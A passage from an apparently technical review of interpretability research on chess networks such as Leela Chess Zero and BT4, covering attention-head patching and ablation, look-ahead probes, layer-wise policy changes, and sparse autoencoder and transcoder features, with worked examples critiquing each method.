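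The result depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Where the squares differ, patching L12H12 had much less effect, and cutting the other 4,095 weights did more harm than cutting the single weight.

### The piece-movement heads

Some of Leela's heads have weights that follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected the weights by eye and found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They left out kings, pawns and queens, partly because they suspect the network handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

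A rook head could help the network work out what a rook would do after it reached h4. To test this, the researchers cut the connections that carry information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They kept the connection back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. For a rook, this removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, about 0.1% of all attention weights. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move still has consequences to work out.

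The log-odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. To translate this into probability, suppose the move starts at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. A fall of 1.5 in log-odds divides the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5:

4 / 4.5 ≈ 0.89, and 0.89 / (1 + 0.89) ≈ 47%.

A move with a probability of 47% may still be the network's first choice if the rest of the probability is spread over several other moves. The 60% is therefore not the share of puzzles in which the network would change its move.

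### What the controls rule out

Leela solves every puzzle in this collection, so almost any damage to the network can only make its answers worse. A fall in log-odds alone is therefore weak evidence that the heads do what the researchers think. As controls, they separately cut connections from the same square in the heads for other piece types and connections from a random square. Both controls had little effect.

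The first control shows that the square does not matter equally to all piece-movement heads. This comparison is demanding for a rook move because there are 49 knight and bishop heads combined, but only 29 rook heads. The second control makes it unlikely that cutting this many connections harms the network regardless of where they are cut.

A random square is a fairly weak control, however, because it is often unreachable for the piece or irrelevant to the tactic. A stricter control would be another square that the same rook could reach but where it would achieve nothing. The third move's target square may also matter because of what is already on it, such as an enemy piece that the rook is about to capture. Cutting the square's connections removes that information along with any information about the future move.

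### From selected puzzles to whole games

The 60% figure applies to forcing positions that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In most game positions, several moves are reasonable and the opponent has a choice of replies, so there may be no single third move whose square a researcher could test. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim the network uses look-ahead in every position.

The choice of puzzles could make the heads look more or less important than they are. Their average effect over all positions is probably smaller than in these puzzles, but one missed tactic can lose a game, so they could still matter a lot to playing strength. Heads that help mainly in quiet positions would rank low in a test on tactical puzzles. Measuring Elo with the piece-movement connections cut throughout each game would help settle this, but the rule for choosing which connections to cut would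 have to work without a known solution.

### High patching scores, small ablation effects

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. When the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, patching L12H12 lowered the log-odds by 0.73, more than patching any other head in the three-move puzzles. When all three moves land on the same square, L11H10 and L11H13 responded more strongly. When the first two moves land on different squares, no head stood out. A ranking of heads averaged over all puzzles therefore depends on the mix of puzzle types.

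Cruz also set individual attention weights to zero in the heads that had responded most to patching.

| Head | Where patching had a clear effect | Effect of cutting weights between the moves' targets |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | Mainly puzzles where the first two moves share a target | Large, especially when the line ends in checkmate |
| L12H17 | Some five-move puzzles | Large, especially when there is no checkmate |
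| L13H3 | Some five-move puzzles | Smaller than for the two heads above |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | Puzzles where the first three moves share a target | Very small |

L11H10 and L11H13 show that a high patching score doesn't guarantee a large effect in a later ablation. But patching replaces a head's whole output on all 64 squares, while the ablation cuts only particular connections.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to an attacking piece's square and 0.1 to the target square of the third move. The attacker's square sends 2 on the original board and −1 on the altered one, and the target square sends 1 on both.

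Output on the original board: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

Output on the altered board: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8

Patching lowers the head's output by 2.7, while cutting the connection from the target lowers it by only 0.1. The head matters, but the researcher has cut the wrong connection.

Something similar may explain the results for L11H10 and L11H13. When several captures happen on one square, the outcome depends on how many pieces on other squares attack and defend it. Cruz examined connections between the squares where moves land, and suggests that the two heads may contribute in a more subtle or indirect way. Setting their whole output to zero would be a fairer test of whether the network depends on them.

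Cruz suggests that L12H12 and L12H17 may complement each other, with one more active in lines that end in checkmate and the other in lines that don't. They may therefore be partly redundant, like Penumbra's duplicate planes. Removing both heads in the same puzzle would test this.

### Decoding future moves

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the target of the third move from Leela's activations. It reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The decoding and patching results are therefore consistent for the third move, whose target is both easy to predict and influential.

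Probing and patching give different results for the opponent's reply. In puzzles where all the moves land on different squares, Cruz could decode the target of the second move with high accuracy, but patching that square had no significant direct effect. This resembles the Stockfish concepts that a probe could find but the network made little use of. Alternatively, the network may need the information but have already combined it with information on other squares.

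Both kinds of evidence are weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the target of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. For the seventh move, the effect was small and the probe was only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

Another of Cruz's experiments used positions where the network's probability was split between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the third-move target of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. General damage to the network would not easily explain this increase. Each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles because few positions met the conditions.

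### How move probabilities change between layers

A head can raise a move's probability in one layer without determining the final choice, because later layers can change that probability. This happens in the policies that Sandmann and colleagues read out after each layer, numbered from 0 to 14. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then checkmating with a rook on h6. The table shows the probabilities of three first moves.

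| First move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (correct) | 27% | 19% | 39% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen to g1 | 23% | 49% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 9% | 28% | 52% | 10% | 0.2% |

Across the layers, the correct move ranks first, falls behind a queen check that gives the queen away, returns to first, falls behind a premature rook move, and finishes first. The network's top move isn't fixed early and then given more probability in later layers. Across 10,000 game positions, the order of moves in the intermediate policies had little correlation with the final order until about layer 12.

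### When the last layer overrides a good move

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer solves it but the final policy gets it wrong. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3%. In 97.0% of them, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy prefers.

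Early layers favour captures, and more than three quarters of the solutions to these puzzles are captures, so an earlier layer can rank the correct move first just because it is a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As in the solved puzzles, cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one puzzle, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

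They also looked at forgotten puzzles where patching showed signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. The look-ahead connection was therefore necessary to keep the move first in those cases, while in the rest, other parts of the network were enough.

The last layer first moves information between squares through attention and then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the attention step, so it usually loses first place during the separate processing. An analysis of attention heads alone would miss this. A head can have a large, accurately measured effect on the correct move's log-odds even though the network plays a different move.

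Removing the last layer would help in many of these puzzles, although it greatly lowers the Elo rating. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The policy is trained to match this distribution of visits, and in 77.5% of the puzzles it was closer to it before the last layer than after. The last layer seems to have learned a preference that improves play in most positions but harms it in these.

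Sandmann and colleagues think the preference is for safety. The moves favoured by later layers do more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, as measured by an old version of Stockfish. To test whether this preference causes the errors, they used a gradient to find a direction in Leela's activations that makes its policy put less weight on reducing threats. They then shifted the activations in that direction and measured how many puzzles the network solved.

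A shift at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the shift, the network also solved 519 more puzzles in a separate collection of 10,000 and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect, so the gains depended on the direction that the gradient identified.

The result supports the safety explanation, but it doesn't show that the shift only restores moves the network had already found. With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate collection that no layer had solved before. Tactical puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, so a general push towards aggression would raise the score even if the network had not overridden any moves it had found. Games against other programs would show whether the more aggressive policy is stronger overall.

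In normal use, Leela's search corrects many of these errors. With enough simulations, it finds the correct move in the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more simulations with the final policy than with the policy read out one layer earlier. In puzzles the network already solves, the final policy makes the search more efficient.

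## Sparse features in Leela Chess Zero

An attention head can do several jobs at once. Ablating the head removes all of them, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Sparse features are directions that an auxiliary model finds in the activations. They are meant to separate the jobs, with a single meaning for each direction. Two studies of Leela ablated such features one at a time.

### Splitting activations into features

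A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *h*, a list of numbers from one point in the network, and tries to reproduce it:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of *f* are the activations of the features, and each column of W₂ is the direction d(i) of one feature. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore the sum of f(i) · d(i) over all features, plus the constant b₂. Training minimises

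‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f(i),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

The second term also affects ablation. It makes activations smaller than they should be for the best reconstruction, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Suppose a feature with a direction of length 1 should have an activation of 5. Minimising (5 − f)² + λf gives f = 5 − λ/2, which is 4.5 when λ is 1. Subtracting this feature from *h* then removes 4.5 and leaves 0.5 behind.

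Lin and colleagues avoid the penalty by keeping only the 30 largest activations on each square. They also use transcoders, which describe what a layer computes instead of what its activations contain. A transcoder takes the input *x* of a layer's MLP, the part that processes each square separately, and learns to predict the MLP's output *y*:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂.

TopK keeps the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each transcoder feature pairs a pattern in the layer's input with a direction the feature adds to the layer's output.

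For the attention part of each layer, they use low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa feature works like a tiny attention head that passes only one number between squares. Its activation on square *q* is

z(q) = Σ A(q, k) · (w · x(k)), summed over all squares *k*,

where A(q, k) is an attention weight and *w* picks out the information the feature carries. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one square, so the researchers can see how much of a feature's activation on h7 comes from d3.

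### Pairs of good and bad continuations

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart looked for features related to Leela's plans. From a starting position, he sampled one continuation that scored best according to Leela's outputs and others that scored lower. He joined the activation for the starting position to the activation for a later position in the continuation, which gave a vector h⁺ for the good continuation and h⁻ for a bad one.

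The autoencoder has 2,048 features in two groups. The common features *c* should describe what the two continuations share, and the differentiating features *d* should describe how they differ. An extra term in the training loss encourages this split:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁.

The double bars with a subscript 1 add up absolute values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first part is zero if the common features have the same activations in both continuations. The second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, d⁺ = (2, 0, 1) and d⁻ = (0, 3, 1) give a penalty of 1, because only the third feature is active in both.

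The split worked poorly. When a linear classifier used the differentiating features to recognise good continuations, 57.5% of those it labelled good really were. With the common features, which should contain nothing that separates the two kinds of continuation, this precision was still 54.1%. Guessing would give 50% if the two kinds were equally frequent. Poupart states in the text that the common features did better, which contradicts the paper's table. Poupart also found features tied to one square of the board and others that responded only to one particular continuation.

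Poupart's summary of the reviews lists the weak classification results and the lack of evidence that the features affect Leela's decisions as main criticisms. He planned an ablation study in response.

### Reconstruction compared with planning

Poupart's poster reports the ablation study, which used Lichess puzzles. He first recorded the network's perplexity on the puzzles. In its usual sense, perplexity is

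P = exp(−average of ln p),

where *p* is the probability of the correct move. A network that always gave the correct move 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that was always certain of it would have a perplexity of 1. Poupart then replaced the activations *h* with their reconstructions ĥ and recorded

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

the share of the variance that the autoencoder reproduces, where h̄ is the average activation. Finally, he ablated each feature in turn and measured both quantities again.

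The poster does not specify how it calculates impact from these numbers. Presumably, a feature's reconstruction impact is the fall in R² when the feature is missing, and its planning impact is the rise in perplexity. Features from the contrastive autoencoder had a higher planning impact and a lower reconstruction impact than features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

A feature's impact on reconstruction can differ from its impact on perplexity because reconstruction depends only on how much the feature changes the activations, while perplexity depends on how that change affects the later layers. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, the output is y = 0.1h₁ + 2h₂, and the reconstruction is perfect. One feature contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 1). Removing the first adds 9 to the squared error but changes the output by only 0.3. Removing the second adds 1 to the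 squared error and changes the output by 2. A ranking by reconstruction impact would put the first feature above the second, even though removing the second changes the output more.

Poupart's result therefore fits the aim of contrastive training, but the comparison may be flawed. Replacing *h* with ĥ does some damage even before any feature is removed, because his autoencoder reproduced only 81% of the variance. Suppose the original perplexity is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.0, and removing one feature raises it to 3.1. Measured against the original network, the feature's impact is 1.1, although removing it added only 0.1. If Poupart used the original perplexity as his baseline, an autoencoder with worse reconstructions would appear to have more important features. Using the perplexity of the complete reconstruction as the baseline would avoid this.

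An average over puzzles also gives little weight to features for rare tactics. If a feature is active in one puzzle in 1,000, and removing it divides the correct move's probability in that puzzle by 10, the average of −ln p rises by 0.0023 and the perplexity by only 0.23%.

Poupart himself calls the poster's analysis of feature relevance shallow and lists generalisation problems with the autoencoders. In the paper, he says that he hand-picked the features he shows and that his way of sampling continuations may have biased the results.

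### Scoring features by subtraction

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a larger Leela network than the one in the attention-head experiments. It has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. They trained one transcoder and one Lorsa model per layer, each with 16,384 features, or 491,520 in total. Each of these 30 models has 30 active features per square, so a position has 57,600 active features, counting a feature once for each square where it is active.

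To score one entry for a move *m*, they subtract its contribution from the network's activations and let the later layers run as usual:

h̃ = h + α · a · d, with α = −1

effect = P(m) after the change − P(m) before it.

Here *a* is the feature's activation on that square and *d* is its direction. A negative effect means that the feature supports the move.

This method avoids the baseline problem in Poupart's study, because the researchers subtract only one contribution from the network's real activations and leave the rest intact. But whatever the auxiliary models fail to describe stays in the network after every ablation. These models explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer, but in the worst layers an ablation could still miss nearly 40% of it, possibly including information about the feature being tested.

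The score is the exact effect of removing one feature on one square, for one move in one position, so there is no prediction to test in that case. It is still open whether the scores predict the effect of removing several features together, or how well the network plays over many positions.

Scoring every active entry in a position would take 57,600 runs of the network. Attribution patching, a gradient estimate used in language models, would need only one backward pass, but it may be least accurate for the features that matter most. In the position with the queen capture on h7, Lin and colleagues scaled ten random active features up and down. The absolute correlation between a feature's scale and the move's probability averaged 0.9985 for these features, and 0.957 for ten drawn from the 100 most influential.

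### The bishop's support for the mate

The queen's capture on h7 is checkmate only because the bishop on d3 protects the square. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75% | 0 |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three features | 23.35% | −0.28 |
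| Subtract twice the contribution of all three features | 0.7% | −4.05 |

Cutting the link had only a small effect, even though the mate depends on the bishop. The cut removes only what these features receive from d3, and the network may also represent the bishop's protection of h7 in other ways.

The near-total collapse in the last row comes from reversing the three features' contributions, not removing them. Setting α = −1 reduces a feature's contribution to zero, while α = −2 makes it the negative of what it was, so the network receives a signal against the bishop's control of h7 instead of no signal. Lin and colleagues give no figure for all three features at α = −1. The probability would be about 5% if the log-odds fell in proportion to α, or about 15% if the probability itself did.

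Lin and colleagues justify the stronger intervention by the similarity of the three bishop features. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For these features it is between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. Lin and colleagues infer that the network spreads the same information over several layers, and they use the double subtraction instead of removing the whole group.

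Suppose six features in different layers each add 1 unit to the same direction. Removing three of them leaves 3 units, while subtracting their contribution twice leaves 0, as if all six were gone. But if there are only four such features, the double subtraction leaves −2 units. Without knowing how many similar features there are, a researcher can't tell whether the intervention removes the information or reverses it.

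### When single ablations mislead

The effects of removing features one at a time don't determine the effect of removing several together. The table shows four ways two features *a* and *b* might combine. In the first two rows both equal 1, and in the others *a* equals 1 and the network computes *b* from *a*.

| Relationship | Output | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
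| Separate contributions | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* compensates for *a* | a + b, with b = 0.7(1 − a) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* passes on *a* | b, with b = a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row describes Penumbra's duplicate planes, and similar features in several layers of Leela could produce the same situation. In the third row, a later layer makes up for damage. While *a* is present, *b* is zero, so its saliency by activation is zero and removing it alone has no effect. When *a* is removed, *b* replaces 70% of it. Lin and colleagues call this kind of repair the hydra effect, after *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in language models.

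Their scores include any such repair, because all later layers recompute after each ablation, but do not measure how large it is. Repeating each ablation with the later layers frozen at their original values could measure this. The difference between the two results would be the amount by which the later layers reduce or increase the ablation's effect.

One of their experiments suggests that information can reach late layers by more than one route. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks its path to h7. A Lorsa feature in the earliest layer marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Three features in the next layer and one in layer 8, all related to attacks near the king,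 dropped to zero on h7, but two features in layer 13 that mark squares where the queen can give check or mate fell by only 15% and 31%.

The network's choice therefore depends on the rook feature being inactive on h7. A score based on removal misses this dependence because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, as with empty squares in an input plane.

Single ablations can also overstate how much the network depends on two features together, as in the last row of the table, where the two single losses add up to twice the joint loss. This probably happens often in BT4. Lin and colleagues took the most influential features for a move, ablated the earlier ones and measured the relative change in the later ones. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the average change was 67.1%. Ablating a feature from one move's set changed features in the other move's set by only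 1.8%. Many of the features that support a move therefore seem to form chains, so adding up their scores would count the same influence more than once.

### Why removing a pawn feature helped

After Lin and colleagues ablated the own-pawn feature on g2, Leela strongly preferred the mate. Ranking features by the size of their effect would therefore put this one near the top, even though it is harmful in this position.

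The raw scores behind the probabilities show how this happened.

| Move | Raw score before | Raw score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (mate) | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.28% |

The mating move's score rose by 1.49, while the scores of its rivals fell by 3.05 and 4.19. The rise alone would have increased the mating move's probability to about 64%, and the falls alone to about 72%. A change in a move's probability therefore combines a feature's effect on that move's score with its effects on the scores of all the other moves. Ranking features by the change in the move's raw score would separate these effects.

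Lin and colleagues explain the improvement by what they call defensive fixation. Without the pawn feature, a later feature related to queen exchanges becomes 37% less active on h3, where the queen stands. They interpret this as the network treating the queen as unprotected, which makes it more likely to move the queen. A feature for threats from an opposing rook or queen also shifts from g2 to g7, which makes the pawn capture on g7 look riskier.

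Tests of both parts of this explanation produced effects in the expected direction, but the effects were small. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points for the pawn feature. Copying the threat feature's activation to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points, compared with 35. The proposed chain may be real, but most of the pawn feature's influence must come from other features or from combinations that these tests did not cover. The label for the queen-exchange feature is also uncertain, because the feature's activation correlates only 0.52 with whether the queen is protected.

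This failure is unusual for BT4, which solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles. Although the own-pawn feature does harm here, a network that lost track of its own pawns in every position would almost certainly play worse. The effect of removing a feature in one position can therefore have the opposite sign to its effect over whole games.

### A different ranking for each move

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two leading moves. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one. If *s* features are in both sets, the similarity is s/(200 − s), so the averages below can be converted into approximate numbers of shared features.

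| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Leading move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Leading move ahead by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

About 87 of the 100 features that matter most for Leela's top-ranked move are missing from the top 100 for the second-ranked move in the same position, so researchers need to specify the move when they report which features matter.

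Some of this separation may arise simply because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. If only two moves had any chance, whatever one gained, the other would lose. Ranking features by the size of their effect would then give both moves the same list, while listing only the features that support each move would give two lists with nothing in common. Lin and colleagues keep the features with the largest influence, which could mean either method. The own-pawn feature on g2 changed the probability of each of the three leading moves by more than 25 points, so it would be high on all three lists if they were ranked by size, but it would support only the two moves that are not mate. The low overlap is much stronger evidence of separate features if the lists are ranked by size.

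The overlap also seems to count the same feature on two squares as two entries, since Lin and colleagues attribute the higher overlap in the fourth row to the shared starting square. BT4 scores a move from the activations on its starting and landing squares, and in the later layers the influential entries are concentrated on those squares. One transcoder feature in the last layer is active on the landing square of the network's preferred move with a precision of 99.2%. It could be important for almost every move and still never count as shared by two lists for the same position, because each move has its own landing square. A ranking that summed each feature's effects over all squares might be more stable than the 7% suggests.

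Any global ranking averages over positions, and the choice of average changes the order. Suppose removing feature A lowers the probability of the best move by 1 percentage point in every position, while removing feature B lowers it by 60 points in one position out of 200 and has no effect elsewhere. A ranks higher, with an average drop of 1 point against 0.3 for B. But removing B could lose more games, because a 60-point drop usually changes which move comes first and a 1-point drop rarely does.

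### What activates a feature

Most work on sparse features in chess doesn't rank the features by their effects. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, and interpreted the features by the positions and squares that activate them most. Many of the features correspond to forks and pins. The paper annotated the first 20 features from each layer. Their order is arbitrary, so this sample is roughly unbiased and is better evidence than a hand-picked set.

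Karvonen and colleagues turned this approach into a measure. They studied a small language model that reads chess games as text, and listed properties such as a knight on f3 or a pinned piece. For each property they found the feature that detects it best and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Their coverage score is the average of these best F1 scores over the whole list. *Playing Dumb* (2026) similarly selects features by their association with labelled chess concepts, then changes their activations in Maia-2, an earlier model of human play.

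Like a probe's accuracy, these measures describe what a feature detects, not how the network uses it. Human ratings have the same limit. In Lin and colleagues' study, three players rated the consistency of activations on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and individual MLP neurons averaged 2.05, but the players saw only when a feature or neuron was active, not the effect of removing it.

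Detection scores help explain some small removal effects. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for a selection of features and checked them against the activations. A feature for squares where the opposing queen threatens mate had a precision of 67% but a recall of only 10%, so it was inactive on nine out of ten of the squares that fit its description. They suggest that the network divides such concepts among several narrower features. Removing one of these would leave the concept intact in most positions, even if nothing duplicated the feature or compensated for its loss. A feature like the queen one, with an F1 score of 0.17, would therefore have a small average effect even if the concept as a whole were vital.

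### Testing the ranking on many positions

Lin and colleagues do not test whether removing their top-ranked features lowers accuracy or playing strength. In their appendices, they discuss how linear the effects are, how they prune the feature lists and how the case study works. They report puzzle results only for the intact network, which solves 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five.

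The same puzzles would be a good way to test whether single ablations identify the features the network depends on. A researcher could rank the features on one set of puzzles, ablate the top 10, 100 or 1,000 together on another set, and measure how many puzzles the network still solves. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features with similar activations would show how much of the loss any damage of that size would cause, and ablating random directions would test whether the sparse features themselves matter. If single ablations do identify the right features, accuracy should fall much faster for the top-ranked features than for either control.

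Such a test could detect small effects, because with 20,000 mate-in-three puzzles the margin of error on an accuracy of 89% is about 0.4 percentage points. The ranking would take more computing time than the test. Scoring every active entry in 1,000 puzzles would take 57.6 million runs, so a practical version would use gradients to choose a few thousand candidates and measure only those exactly.

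Mate puzzles would still favour features for attacks on the king. Features for pawn structure or endgames might rank low and yet decide many games. To measure their importance, the researcher would have to rank the features on ordinary game positions and then play complete games between the ablated and intact policies, both without search. Removing one of the 491,520 features would probably lower the network's Elo too little to measure, so these games would have to test groups of features.
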